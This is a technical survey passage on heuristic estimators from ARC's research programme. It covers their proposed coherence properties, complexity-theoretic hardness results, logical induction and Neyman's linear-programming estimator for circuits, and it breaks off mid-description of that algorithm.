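# Coherence properties of heuristic estimators and the limits of efficient computation

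## Heuristic estimators, their proposed properties, and what counts as efficient

A heuristic estimator is a hypothetical algorithm that takes a mathematical expression and a set of formal arguments about it, and returns a best guess of the expression's value. Christiano, Neyman and Xu introduced the idea in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI safety. They started from the way mathematicians estimate quantities without proof. For example, number theorists can estimate with some confidence roughly how many pairs of primes below a given bound differ by two, although nobody has proved that there are infinitely many such pairs. Proofs follow exact rules that a computer can check, and a heuristic estimator would be a way of writing down rules for the reasoning behind such estimates, which currently has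 none.

No one has found a satisfactory heuristic estimator. Researchers have proposed properties that one ought to have, built partial constructions, and proved theorems about which properties an algorithm can combine and how long it must run to do so. ARC studies the subject mainly because it hopes to explain the behaviour of neural networks, where it expects tight formal proofs to be out of reach, but most of the results concern circuits, matrices and random variables.

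### A sum of twenty digits

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) uses a small sum to illustrate the desired behaviour of a heuristic estimator. Y is the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point in the square roots of the integers from 101 to 120. G(Y | Π) denotes the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π (the G stands for "guesser").

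With no arguments, there is no reason to favour one digit over another, so the natural guess for each is the average of 0 to 9, which is 4.5. This gives G(Y | no arguments) = 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that √101 lies between 10.049875 and 10.049876, which a reader can check by squaring both numbers, shows that its sixth decimal digit is 5. The estimate then becomes 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. A second argument shows that the sixth decimal digit of √102 is 4, which brings the estimate back to 90. After all twenty such arguments, the estimate equals the true value, 78.

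An argument can also help without settling anything. Suppose that it places √101 only between 10.049875 and 10.049879. The sixth digit is then 5, 6, 7 or 8, the guess for that digit rises from 4.5 to 6.5, and the guess for the sum rises to 92. (The paper gives these bounds as an example about the seventh digit, apparently a slip.)

The notation deliberately resembles a conditional expectation, the average of a random quantity given some information. Here, though, Y is a fixed number, and the arguments differ from line to line only in how much of the calculation they contain.

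### The comparison with a proof verifier

A proof verifier is a program that checks whether a purported proof of a formal statement is valid, but does not find the proof itself. Christiano and colleagues modelled their 2022 heuristic estimator on proof verifiers. People or other programs supply the arguments, and the estimator computes the estimate those arguments support.

A verifier returns "unknown" until it receives a valid proof or disproof, whereas an estimator always returns a number, even for an empty set of arguments. Later considerations can overturn a heuristic argument but not a valid proof, so the estimator takes a set of arguments. If Alice has found a reason to expect a large value and Bob has found a reason to expect a small one, the estimator has to combine the two into one guess.

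A heuristic estimator should therefore rely on the arguments it is given, even when a more accurate estimate is easy to compute. A pocket calculator finds the sixth digit of √101 at once, but the desired estimate without arguments is still 4.5. Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), makes the same point about circuits. It uses the name "deductive estimation algorithm" for the same kind of object. Running a circuit on one input is easy, but the estimate for that input may be wrong unless the arguments include the run.

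Because the estimator is given the arguments and does not have to find them, its running time is measured against the combined length of the expression and the arguments. The search for the arguments, which might take a mathematician years, is not counted. A very large set of arguments also allows the estimator much more time. A circuit with n input bits has 2ⁿ possible inputs, and someone could in principle supply a separate argument about each. As Neyman notes, an algorithm that is fast relative to its whole input may then take time exponential in the size of the circuit.

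### The six properties of 2022

Christiano, Neyman and Xu wanted the estimates to behave like expectations, to respond to arguments, and to ignore what has no bearing on the matter. They turned these wishes into six properties. In the G notation of the later paper, the simplest concerns constants. For any number c and any arguments Π,

G(c | Π) = c.

This property applies only to numbers written as numerals. Christiano and colleagues noted in 2024 that it does not by itself require G(2 · 2 | Π) to equal 4, because 2 · 2 is an unevaluated expression.

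Linearity is the next. For any expressions X and Y and any constants a and b,

G(aX + bY | Π) = a·G(X | Π) + b·G(Y | Π),

with the same arguments Π throughout. The digit sum used it silently when it added up twenty separate guesses. It may look too weak to exclude anything, but the 2022 paper describes a natural-looking estimator that fails it. Let the only admissible arguments be proofs of upper and lower bounds, and let the estimate be the midpoint between the best lower bound and the best upper bound. Take two quantities A and B, each equal to 0 or 1, with definitions so tangled that nobody can prove anything more about them. The products AB, A(1−B), (1−A)B and (1−A)(1−B) each lie between 0 and 1, so the midpoint estimate for each is ½, and the four estimates add up to 2. Yet exactly one of the four products equals 1, whatever A and B are, so their sum is 1. A reasonable guess for each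 would have been ¼.

Respect for proofs ties the estimates to ordinary mathematics. If there is a proof that X ≥ 0, then there must be a corresponding heuristic argument π such that

G(X | π, π₁, …, πₙ) ≥ 0

for every choice of further arguments π₁, …, πₙ. The last clause makes the property strong: no later argument, however misleading, can undo a proof. Together with linearity and the rule for constants, it handles other bounds too. A proof that X is at most 10 is a proof that 10 − X ≥ 0, and so it yields an argument that holds the estimate of X at or below 10. If X and Y are provably equal, there is likewise an argument that forces their estimates to agree. What counts as a proof depends on the proof system, and the authors want an estimator that respects as many proofs as possible.

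Indifference to irrelevant arguments, which the authors call independence of irrelevant arguments, says that

G(X | π, Π) = G(X | Π) whenever π is irrelevant to X.

The formula is exact, but the condition that an argument be irrelevant is not. In the digit example, a computation of √150 should presumably leave the estimate at 90. A computation of √404 to six decimal places is relevant, though it looks just as unrelated, because √404 is twice √101 and halving the result gives the sixth digit of √101. Whether an argument is relevant can thus depend on connections that nobody has pointed out yet. Neyman also found irrelevance difficult to define formally.

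Indifference to repetition and order requires the estimator to give equal estimates for two lists that contain the same arguments, even if the order differs or some arguments are repeated. In the 2024 paper, Π denotes a set, so this property holds automatically because a set has no order or duplicates.

The last property gives the 2022 paper its title. The presumption of independence is the rule that

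G(XY | Π) = G(X | Π) · G(Y | Π)

if the arguments in Π provide no reason to think that X and Y are related. The mathematician Terence Tao had stated much the same principle in a blog post of 2012, as a "basic heuristic" for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims. The guess about pairs of primes shows how it works. A random whole number up to N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N. If x being prime and x + 2 being prime are treated as independent, both happen with probability 1/(ln N)², and one expects about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N. Someone may then point out that a prime x above 2 is odd, so that x + 2 is odd as well and twice as likely to be prime. Divisibility by 3, 5, 7 and so on pulls the other way. The known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%.

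The same rule fails badly for pairs of primes x and x + 1. It again predicts about N/(ln N)² pairs, but one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. Christiano, Neyman and Xu accept this because they treat the presumption as a default, which an argument about even numbers should overturn. They still think it is widely useful. After sampling from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory, they estimated that they could find a heuristic argument of this kind that convinced them for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, since without a formal definition nobody can measure how often equally convincing arguments support false conclusions.

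Four of the six properties are formal: constants, linearity, respect for proofs (given a chosen proof system), and indifference to repetition and order. The presumption of independence and the indifference to irrelevant arguments are informal, because "no reason to think" and "irrelevant" have no definition. Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that satisfied all six, and they did not claim that satisfying all six would make an estimator reasonable. No one can prove a theorem about the whole list while two properties are undefined, so the theorems concern the formal properties, alone or with later additions such as 0-1 boundedness (estimates of a probability stay between 0 and 1) and iterated estimation (the estimator's estimate of its own later estimate equals its present estimate).

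The proposed properties deliberately omit a requirement that each further argument bring the estimate closer to the truth, or at least no further away, because even an ideal estimator is not expected to meet it. For example, let A, B and C each be +1 or −1, with an estimate of 0 for their sum. A proof that A = 1 should raise the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the error grows from 1 to 2 even though the proof is valid and the estimator handled it correctly. The same happens with the digit sum, where the first argument moved the estimate from 90 to 90.5 and the answer was 78.

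### What counts as efficient

The 2022 definition requires a heuristic estimator to be an efficient program. Computer scientists usually take "efficient" to mean polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. For an input of 100 bits, an algorithm that takes n³ steps needs a million of them, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰. The class P consists of the yes-or-no problems that polynomial-time algorithms can solve. Because even an algorithm that takes n⁵⁰ steps counts as polynomial-time, a proof that a problem has no polynomial-time algorithm is a strong result, while a proof that it has one may have little practical value.

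Much of the theory concerns Boolean circuits, networks of simple gates (AND, OR, NOT and the like) that turn n input bits into one output bit. The acceptance probability of a circuit is the fraction of its 2ⁿ possible inputs on which it outputs 1. A 3CNF formula is a circuit of an especially plain kind. Each of its clauses joins three variables or negated variables by OR, and the formula joins the clauses by AND. Neyman gives this one, with ∨ for OR, ∧ for AND and ¬ for NOT:

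(x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₄).

There are 16 ways to set the four variables. The left-hand clause fails only when x₁, x₂ and x₃ are all 0, which accounts for 2 settings because x₄ is free. The right-hand clause fails only when x₁ is 1 and x₂ and x₄ are 0, which accounts for another 2. The clauses never fail together, because x₁ would have to be both 0 and 1. So 16 − 4 = 12 settings satisfy the formula, and its acceptance probability is ¾, or 48/64. Each clause holds with probability ⅞, so the presumption of independence gives a close estimate of (⅞)² = 49/64. The estimate is 1/64 too high because independence implies that both clauses fail together with probability 1/64, when the true probability is 0.

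This bookkeeping is easy with two clauses, but when hundreds of clauses share variables, no known method avoids exponential work in every case. The complexity class NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. The standard example is whether a 3CNF formula has a satisfying assignment, where the assignment is the certificate. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the corresponding counting problems, where the answer is the number of certificates. For the formula above, the NP answer is "yes" and the #P answer is 12.

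To show that a problem is hard, one usually gives a reduction: a polynomial-time method for solving one problem with the help of any solver for another. Suppose that a program could count the satisfying assignments of formulas built the other way round, as an OR of ANDs. To count those of a 3CNF formula, negate it, run the program, and subtract the result from 2ⁿ. The negation of the example is

(¬x₁ ∧ ¬x₂ ∧ ¬x₃) ∨ (x₁ ∧ ¬x₂ ∧ ¬x₄),

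which has 4 satisfying assignments, and 16 − 4 = 12. So counting for an OR of ANDs is at least as hard as counting for 3CNF formulas. Yet finding a single satisfying assignment of an OR of ANDs is trivial, since it is enough to make one bracket true. Counting can be hard where finding is easy. A problem is #P-hard if every problem in #P reduces to it, and both of these counting problems are. Hardness results for heuristic estimators have the same form, with the estimator in the role of the solver.

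PP is also a class of yes-or-no problems, which ask whether more than half of a computation's random paths accept. For circuits, the typical problem is whether the acceptance probability exceeds ½. A few such majority questions are enough to recover the exact count of accepted inputs. To test whether a circuit with n input bits accepts more than t inputs, one can add an input bit y. When y is 0, the new circuit behaves like the old one, and when y is 1, it accepts exactly 2ⁿ − t settings of the other bits. The new circuit therefore accepts more than half of its inputs exactly when the old one accepts more than t. In the example, t = 11 gives 12 + 5 = 17 acceptances out of 32, which is a majority, and t = 12 gives 12 + 4 = 16, which is not, so the count must be 12. Halving the range of possible counts with each question finds the count in at most n + 1 questions. If P were equal to PP, exact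 counting would therefore be efficient.

The same construction shows that the better-known conjecture P ≠ NP implies P ≠ PP. When t = 0, the majority question becomes whether the formula has any satisfying assignment, so a fast method for PP would also solve every problem in NP quickly. Nobody has proved either inequality, but P ≠ PP is the weaker assumption. No one has shown that it implies P ≠ NP, and counting might stay hard even if someone discovered a fast way to find satisfying assignments. A theorem that needs only P ≠ PP is therefore safer than one that needs P ≠ NP.

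### Three questions to keep apart

ARC describes the problem left open in 2022 as whether any computationally efficient heuristic estimator formalises intuitively valid reasoning about mathematical quantities. For any combination of properties, this problem divides into separate questions that can have different answers.

One question is whether any procedure has the properties, however long it runs. A program may then evaluate expressions by brute force, so if no procedure has the properties, they contradict one another. If some procedure does have them, the next question is whether a polynomial-time one does. A negative answer to this second question usually depends on an assumption such as P ≠ PP, and the properties can still describe an ideal even if no polynomial-time procedure meets it.

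A fast algorithm may have every property on a list and still give estimates that no mathematician would endorse. For example, Neyman constructs a polynomial-time algorithm that satisfies linearity and respect for proofs, but calls its estimates "in some sense arbitrary". Because coherence may not be enough, Christiano and colleagues proposed a further test in 2022. For each informal argument that experts already trust, such as the one about pairs of primes, there should be a formal version that keeps the estimate close to the value the argument supports, whatever misleading arguments anyone adds. An estimator could pass on any finite list of examples if its author wrote the expected answers into the code, so Christiano and colleagues planned to keep a large private set of examples for testing.

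## Slow procedures that satisfy the properties

An estimator with unlimited time can easily meet most of the formal properties, either by evaluating every expression exactly or by averaging over every possibility that nobody has ruled out. Logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time, also meets several of the properties, but only in the long run.

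### Exact evaluation

The simplest procedure ignores the arguments in Π and computes Y exactly, so G(Y | Π) is always the value of Y. To find a circuit's acceptance probability, it runs the circuit on every input and takes the fraction of outputs that are 1. The following check is derived from the definitions, not taken from the literature.

The property for constants holds because the value of the numeral c is c. Linearity holds because the value of aX + bY is, by definition, a times the value of X plus b times the value of Y.

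An estimator that computes the value of Y exactly respects proofs, provided that the proof system proves only true statements. A proof of Y ≥ 0 then guarantees that this value is at least 0, and the estimate equals it no matter what arguments anyone adds. The argument that the property requires can therefore be anything, even an empty string. The 0-1 bounds also hold, because the fraction of inputs that a circuit accepts is always between 0 and 1.

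The procedure also satisfies iterated estimation. It returns the value of Y as its estimate, so the expression G(Y | Π) has the same value as Y, and the procedure's estimate of its own later estimate equals its present estimate. However, if Y were defined as 1 − G(Y | Π), the procedure would have to evaluate Y before it could evaluate Y, and it would never stop. Allowing each expression to refer only to estimates of simpler expressions prevents this.

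Exact evaluation never uses the presumption of independence. The product rule is trivial for two fixed numbers, since the value of XY is the product of their values, but it is a substantive assumption for quantities that vary over inputs, such as the two clauses of the small 3CNF formula. Presuming that the clauses are independent gives the formula an acceptance probability of 49/64, whereas exact evaluation directly returns the true value, 48/64. It also returns 78 for the sum of twenty digits without first estimating it as 90.

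The difference is larger in an example that Christiano and colleagues gave in 2022. SHA-256 is a standard hash function, a circuit that scrambles its input into 256 output bits. The problem is to estimate whether any 256-bit string makes all the output bits 0. If the output bits behave like independent coin flips, each string has a 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance of doing so. There are 2²⁵⁶ strings, and if their outputs are also independent of each other, the chance that at least one works is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%. Exact evaluation would give 0 or 1, but it might have to try all 2²⁵⁶ strings.

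Checking every input is impractical even for much smaller circuits. A circuit with 100 input bits needs 2¹⁰⁰ evaluations, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion per second, and each further input bit doubles the time. For a claim about infinitely many numbers, such as the twin prime conjecture, checking case by case may never finish.

### Averaging over what nobody has ruled out

Probability theory offers a procedure that does respond to arguments. It starts with every possible assignment of values to the unknown quantities and removes those that contradict something proved. It then puts a probability distribution on the remaining assignments and estimates Y as its average under that distribution.

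This procedure fixes the problem with the midpoint estimator, whose estimates for AB, A(1−B), (1−A)B and (1−A)(1−B) added up to 2. If A and B are each 0 or 1 and nothing has been proved, there are four possible assignments. If these are equally likely, the estimate of each product is ¼, and the four estimates add up to 1. Suppose someone then proves that A and B are not both 0. Three assignments remain, so the estimate of AB rises to ⅓ and the estimates of A and B each rise to ⅔. The estimate of AB no longer equals the product of the estimates of A and B, which is 4/9. This is correct because the proof relates A and B, so they should no longer be treated as independent.

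The average of a constant is that constant, and averages are linear. If Y ≥ 0 in every remaining assignment, its average is at least 0, and this remains so because further proofs only rule out assignments. Bounds between 0 and 1 hold for the same reason. The procedure also satisfies the law of iterated expectations if later estimates come from the same distribution conditioned on new facts. In the example, the estimate of A + B is 1 before anything is proved. Computing A moves it to ½ or 1½ with equal probability, and these average to 1.

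The procedure's estimate depends on which assignments count as possible. The usual answer is to allow only those that obey all of logic, and *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains why this fails. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies φ, so anyone who obeys the laws of probability must be at least as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2. Similarly, an assignment that obeys all of logic must give every computation its true result. Only one such assignment exists for a finite calculation, and averaging over it is the same as exact evaluation. To represent uncertainty, the procedure must therefore keep assignments that are impossible but not yet proved impossible. *Logical Induction* notes that this relaxation does not determine what probabilities to use before a proof is found.

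A common answer is to choose the distribution with maximum entropy, −Σ p log p, which measures how spread out a distribution is. If proofs only rule out assignments from a finite list, the maximum-entropy distribution makes the remaining ones equally likely. If some averages are also known, it is the most spread-out distribution with those averages.

Christiano and colleagues think that maximum entropy gives the right guess in some cases. Suppose X, Y and Z each have average 0 and variance 1, the averages of XY and YZ are both 0.9, and nothing is known directly about XZ. Maximum entropy gives XZ an average of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which reflects the link through Y. The average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is then 0.42. Guessing 0 for XZ would make it −1.2, which is impossible because a square can't be negative.

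Sometimes no maximum-entropy distribution exists. Suppose that X has average 0, X² has average 1, and X⁴ has average 100. For a Gaussian, or bell curve, with average 0 and variance 1, the average of X⁴ is only 3. One can raise it to 100 by giving X a tiny probability ε of a value near (97/ε)^¼. As ε shrinks, the entropy approaches that of the Gaussian without reaching it, while the average of X⁶ grows without limit, so maximum entropy gives no finite estimate for X⁶. In other problems, the maximum-entropy distribution exists but is hard to find. For example, Christiano and colleagues know of no polynomial-time method for approximating the maximum-entropy estimate of the average product of six variables, given the joint distribution of every five of them.

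The procedure also needs a starting distribution. A natural choice is to give each variable its own distribution, make the variables independent, and then condition on any proven relations between them. This is close to what Terence Tao calls the "advanced heuristic", under which we expect two events with an obvious correlation to be independent given the data that causes it, if we suspect no other correlation. But for a circuit, the distribution of the output gate is the acceptance probability, so taking each variable's distribution as given may assume the answer.

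Conditioning on a statement can also give a misleading estimate, even when the statement has a valid proof. Christiano and colleagues raise this problem for the Cramér model, which treats the primes as a random set that includes each integer x above 1 with probability 1/ln x. If anyone may prove a property of the primes and then treat the primes as a random set with that property, they write, "we can trivially produce arbitrary conclusions." They do not explain how, but a small example shows it. Take a bit c and twenty other bits, with all 2²¹ assignments equally likely. Someone computes the twenty bits, gets the string s, and proves the statement "c = 1, or the twenty bits are s". The statement is true because its second half is true. Conditioning on it leaves 2²⁰ assignments with c = 1 and one with c = 0, so the estimate of c rises from ½ to more than 0.999999, even if c is 0.

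A separate proof of the twenty bits returns the estimate to ½, but an opponent can do the same thing again with twenty new bits. Every step obeys the laws of probability, but the procedure conditions on the statement proved without accounting for how someone chose it or which half of the statement made it true. An estimator with all the formal properties can therefore still accept a spurious argument.

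Finally, the averages are as hard to compute as exact counts. Suppose we know that four unknown bits satisfy the small 3CNF formula. Twelve assignments remain, and x₂ = 1 in eight of them, so the estimate of x₂ is ⅔. Given x₂ = 1, both clauses hold and the other three bits are free, so each gets ½ in turn. The product ⅔ × ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/12 is the probability of one particular assignment. Since all the remaining assignments are equally likely, there are twelve of them. The same steps recover the count for any satisfiable formula, using one average per variable. A fast program for these averages would therefore give a fast way to count satisfying assignments, which is a #P-hard problem.

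### Checking whether probabilities fit together

A procedure that avoids the averages by writing down plausible probabilities directly must still check that some distribution agrees with them. Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988) showed in *Probabilistic Satisfiability* that this check is hard too. They took the problem from the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, who gave the example of assigning probability 0.8 to A, 0.3 to B, and 0.6 to "A implies B". No distribution agrees with all three numbers, because "A implies B" holds only when A is false or B is true. Those events have probabilities 0.2 and 0.3, so the implication can have probability at most 0.5.

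In general, the input is a list of m clauses over n true-or-false variables, with a probability for each clause. The unknowns are the probabilities of the 2ⁿ truth assignments. They must be non-negative and add up to 1, and for each clause, the probabilities of the assignments that satisfy it must add up to the clause's given probability. This is a linear program, a system of linear equations and inequalities, whose size grows exponentially with n.

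A "yes" answer nevertheless has a short certificate. The system has m + 1 equations, and by linear programming theory, if it has a solution, it has one with at most m + 1 non-zero probabilities. For 50 clauses over 100 variables, the certificate needs at most 51 of the 2¹⁰⁰ truth assignments, along with their probabilities. The problem is therefore in NP. It is also at least as hard as any other problem in NP, because ordinary satisfiability is the special case in which every clause has probability 1. This makes the problem NP-complete, so it has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP.

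The problem stays NP-complete even if no clause has more than two variables, although ordinary satisfiability is then easy. Georgakopoulos and colleagues proved this by a reduction from the problem of colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. They gave each point three variables, one per colour, each with probability ⅓. Two-variable clauses with probability 1 forbid a point from having two colours and forbid linked points from sharing one. At most one of a point's three variables can then be true, and their probabilities add up to 1, so exactly one is true in every assignment with positive probability. Each such assignment is therefore a legal colouring. Conversely, rotating the colours of a legal colouring produces two more, and giving each of the three colourings probability ⅓ gives every variable its required probability.

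The check takes polynomial time in some cases, such as when each clause has at most two variables and the links between variables form a tree.

The theorem concerns probabilities that someone else has fixed, but an estimator can choose its own, so the theorem does not rule out fast coherent estimation. For example, an estimator could put probability 1 on the assignment that makes every variable false. It could then quickly compute a probability of 0 or 1 for each clause, and these probabilities would be coherent. But a proof that x₁ is true would contradict that choice, and finding an assignment that agrees with everything proved is the satisfiability problem again. An efficient estimator that respects proofs cannot represent its beliefs in this way.

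### Logical induction

Garrabrant and his co-authors, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, required coherence only in the long run rather than at every moment. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to all statements in a formal language and revises them day by day, while a slow deductive process supplies proved theorems. The method is computable, meaning that a program can carry it out. Garrabrant and colleagues treat computability as a real restriction, one that rules out an earlier proposal by Marcus Hutter and others, which has no computable approximation.

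"Logical Induction" defines a good sequence of probabilities by treating the probabilities as market prices. A share in statement φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, and its price on day n is Pₙ(φ), the probability the inductor assigns to φ that day. The sequence meets the logical induction criterion, roughly, if no trading strategy that a polynomial-time program can generate earns unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum.

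Suppose the market prices "this program outputs 0" and "this program outputs 1" at 60 cents each. A trader can sell one share of each for a total of $1.20 and gain at least 20 cents, because at most one of the statements can be true and the trader will owe at most $1. If the market kept mispricing programs this way, and a fast trader could recognise the pattern, the trader's profits would grow without limit. A logical inductor must therefore learn to keep such prices from adding up to much more than $1, often long before anyone can run the programs. In the limit its prices are fully coherent, so if φ implies ψ, for example, the limiting price of φ is at most that of ψ.

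Its theorems about its own later beliefs come close to iterated estimation. Write Eₙ(X) for the inductor's expectation on day n of a quantity X between 0 and 1, and let f(n) be a later day, chosen by a rule that is not too slow to compute. The theorem on expected future expectations states that

Eₙ(Xₙ) − Eₙ(E_f(n)(Xₙ)) → 0 as n grows,

for every sequence of quantities X₁, X₂, … that a polynomial-time program can write down. The inner expectation is the one it will hold on day f(n). A companion theorem, "no expected net update", makes the same claim for probabilities: the gap between Pₙ(φₙ) and the day-n expectation of P_f(n)(φₙ) shrinks to zero.

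These theorems do not by themselves show that the inductor trusts its later beliefs. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) points out that a reasoner who gives φ probability 0.5 could satisfy the no-update condition and still distrust its future self. It might think it equally likely to become certain of φ or certain of its negation, so that its expected later probability is still 0.5, but expect to be wrong either way. A separate self-trust theorem rules this out by showing that, in the long run, the inductor's present probability for φ, given that its later probability for φ will exceed some number p, is at least about p.

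The theorem uses the later probability only to limited precision, through a weight that rises gradually from 0 to 1 just above p. A sharp test of whether the probability exceeds p would run into self-reference. For example, let φ state that its own later probability will be at most ½. If that probability is above ½, φ is false, so the inductor could not give φ a probability of ½ or more conditional on the test being passed.

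Iterated estimation requires a heuristic estimator to satisfy an exact equation for every expression and every pair of a smaller and a larger set of arguments. The inductor's theorems concern days rather than arguments, and they describe whole sequences as n grows, so they guarantee nothing about a particular expression on a particular day.

The criterion limits the traders to polynomial time, but the inductor itself is claimed only to be computable. Garrabrant and colleagues write that their algorithm "does not use its resources efficiently" and that its guarantees hold only in the limit or with poor bounds on how soon they take effect. They call it theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical.

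A logical inductor would be the wrong kind of estimator even if it were fast. It learns to assign a probability of about 10% to the claim that a distant digit of π is a 7, which resembles the default guess of 4.5 for an unknown digit. But it does so by learning which prices traders can't exploit across many such claims. According to Christiano and colleagues, such a system would not revise its probability for the twin prime conjecture when given the usual heuristic argument. It would start to rely on such arguments only after they had predicted well.

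### Why existence is too cheap a test

Exact evaluation satisfies constants, linearity, respect for proofs, 0-1 boundedness and iterated estimation together, so these properties are consistent with one another. It also satisfies any other property that only requires estimates to stand in a relation that the true values always satisfy, because its estimates are the true values. Adding more properties of this kind will therefore never exclude it.

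Christiano and colleagues also want an estimate to reflect a reason why the quantity has its value, which brute force does poorly. As a rough measure of how well an argument explains a claim, they suggest the logarithm of the estimated probability that the claim is true, minus the length of the argument. Consider a circuit with three input bits that outputs 1 on all eight inputs. With no argument, treating the outputs as coin flips gives a probability of 2⁻⁸, which scores −8 in base-2 logarithms. Checking all eight inputs raises the probability to 1, whose logarithm is 0, but if each check counts as one step, the argument has length 8 and the score is still −8. A two-step proof would score −2. They regard the exact formula as too crude, because some steps are more surprising than others. Still, they would consider an estimator unreasonable if checking every input were the only way to get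 it to estimate that a circuit always outputs 1.

ARC asks for a computationally efficient estimator because a time limit rules out brute force. A polynomial-time procedure given a circuit with 100 inputs and a few short arguments cannot run the circuit 2¹⁰⁰ times. Unless it has some fast way to count, its estimates must sometimes be wrong, and wrong estimates do not automatically satisfy the coherence properties as true values do.

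## Linearity and respect for proofs together: an efficient estimator by linear programming

A fast algorithm can produce estimates that are coherent even when they are wrong. The last technical chapter of Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, presents a polynomial-time algorithm that estimates the acceptance probabilities of Boolean circuits and satisfies linearity and respect for proofs.

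Christiano and colleagues proposed circuits as a test case in 2022. The question of how often a circuit outputs 1 generalises the question of whether a logical formula is always true, and it involves no statements about infinitely many numbers. They expected that anyone who could not produce coherent estimates for circuits would also fail with more complex arguments.

### Linearity for circuits

Let C be a circuit with inputs x₁, …, xₙ, and let p(C) be its acceptance probability. Fixing x₁ at 0 leaves a smaller circuit, C[x₁ = 0]. Half of all inputs have x₁ = 0 and half have x₁ = 1, so p(C) is the average of p(C[x₁ = 0]) and p(C[x₁ = 1]). In the thesis, an estimator satisfies linearity if its estimates obey the same rule:

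G(C | Π) = ½ · (G(C[xᵢ = 0] | Π) + G(C[xᵢ = 1] | Π))

for every circuit C, every input xᵢ and every set of arguments Π. Here G(C | Π) is short for the estimate of p(C). This is narrower than the general form of linearity, which covers any weighted sum of expressions. The circuit form only relates circuits that come from the same original by fixing inputs. It requires nothing, for example, of the estimates for a circuit and its negation.

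Applying the rule to each input bit in turn shows that G(C | Π) must equal the average of G(C[x] | Π) over all 2ⁿ complete inputs x. The circuit C[x] has no free inputs, so its acceptance probability is its output C(x), which is 0 or 1. If the estimate for every C[x] were correct, G(C | Π) would be the exact acceptance probability of C, which is #P-hard to compute. An efficient linear estimator must therefore be wrong about C[x] for some x, unless the inputs a circuit accepts can be counted efficiently.

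The logic paper *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar pair of conditions. If a counting procedure is locally consistent and gives the right answer once every input bit has a value, its result must be close to the theory's own approximate acceptance probability.

The circuit rule already excludes one natural algorithm. Christiano and colleagues describe a procedure that gives each input a probability of ½ and works through the gates, treating the two inputs of every gate as independent. In their three-input example, it estimates an acceptance probability of 30/64, but the true value is 16/64. When all three inputs are fixed, the procedure runs the circuit and gets the right output, so its estimates for the eight complete inputs average 16/64. Linearity requires the estimate for the whole circuit to equal this average, so the procedure violates it.

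### Proofs about particular circuits

The thesis states respect for proofs in terms of linear inequalities. There must be a polynomial-time algorithm that takes circuits C₁, …, Cₖ and a proof that

a₁p(C₁) + … + aₖp(Cₖ) ≤ b,

where a₁, …, aₖ and b are rational numbers, and outputs an argument π such that

a₁G(C₁ | Π) + … + aₖG(Cₖ | Π) ≤ b

for every set of arguments Π that contains π. As in the general form of the property, a proof that two circuits have equal acceptance probabilities forces their estimates to agree. Without such a proof the estimates may differ, even if one circuit is a gate-for-gate copy of the other.

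The proved statements are restricted to linear inequalities because a sensible estimate can contradict some other kinds of statement. Suppose someone proves that p(C) is either below ⅓ or above ⅔, without showing which. An estimate of ½ is sensible, although it contradicts the proved statement. Linear inequalities do not cause this problem, because if every possible set of values satisfies one, so does their average. The same holds for all convex constraints, meaning those whose solutions include every point between any two solutions. Neyman sketches an extension of his algorithm to convex constraints, but in general it satisfies them only to within a small error.

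Respect for proofs also applies only to particular circuits. For example, one short proof shows that p(C[x]) ≥ 0 for all 2ⁿ inputs x, but respect for proofs only guarantees a separate argument for each x that keeps its estimate non-negative. It does not guarantee a single argument that works for every x, and a large circuit has too many inputs to supply all the separate arguments.

### The algorithm in four steps

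Neyman calls his algorithm G_lin because it builds a linear model of a circuit's outputs. A partial assignment A fixes some of a circuit's input bits, and the base circuit is the original circuit with nothing fixed. μ(A) is the fraction of the base circuit's possible inputs that agree with A. If A fixes three input bits, for example, μ(A) = ⅛. μ(A, B) is the fraction that agree with both A and B, which is 0 if A and B contradict each other.

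The model gives a score to each partial assignment that appears in the arguments. Its prediction for a complete input is the sum of the scores of the partial assignments that agree with that input. To estimate a circuit C[A], the algorithm averages these predictions over the inputs that agree with A. These averages automatically satisfy linearity, so the remaining task is to find scores that fit the proofs.

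The algorithm first checks each argument in Π. If the argument is a valid proof of a linear inequality between acceptance probabilities, the algorithm adds the inequality to a list. Otherwise, it ignores the argument.

The second step adds equations that must hold between circuits with the same base. Suppose the list mentions C[x₁ = 0], C[x₁ = 1], C[x₂ = 0] and C[x₂ = 1]. The acceptance probabilities of the first two must have the same sum as those of the last two, because both sums equal 2p(C). This is true even if no argument mentions C itself. To find all such equations, the algorithm takes the partial assignments A₁, …, Aₘ that the list mentions for a given base circuit, and builds an m × m matrix M with μ(Aᵢ, Aⱼ) in row i and column j. Each vector (v₁, …, vₘ) perpendicular to all the columns of M gives an equation

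v₁μ(A₁)p(C[A₁]) + … + vₘμ(Aₘ)p(C[Aₘ]) = 0.

Without these equations, the next step could choose numbers that no set of scores can reproduce.

The third step solves the linear program, finding a number p̂ for each circuit on the list so that together these numbers satisfy every inequality and equation. The algorithm has not yet used the circuit it is supposed to estimate, so it gets the same values of p̂ whichever circuit it is given. This keeps its estimates for different circuits consistent with each other.

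In the fourth step, the algorithm looks at the requested circuit C[A] and finds the scores β₁, …, βₘ for its base circuit by solving

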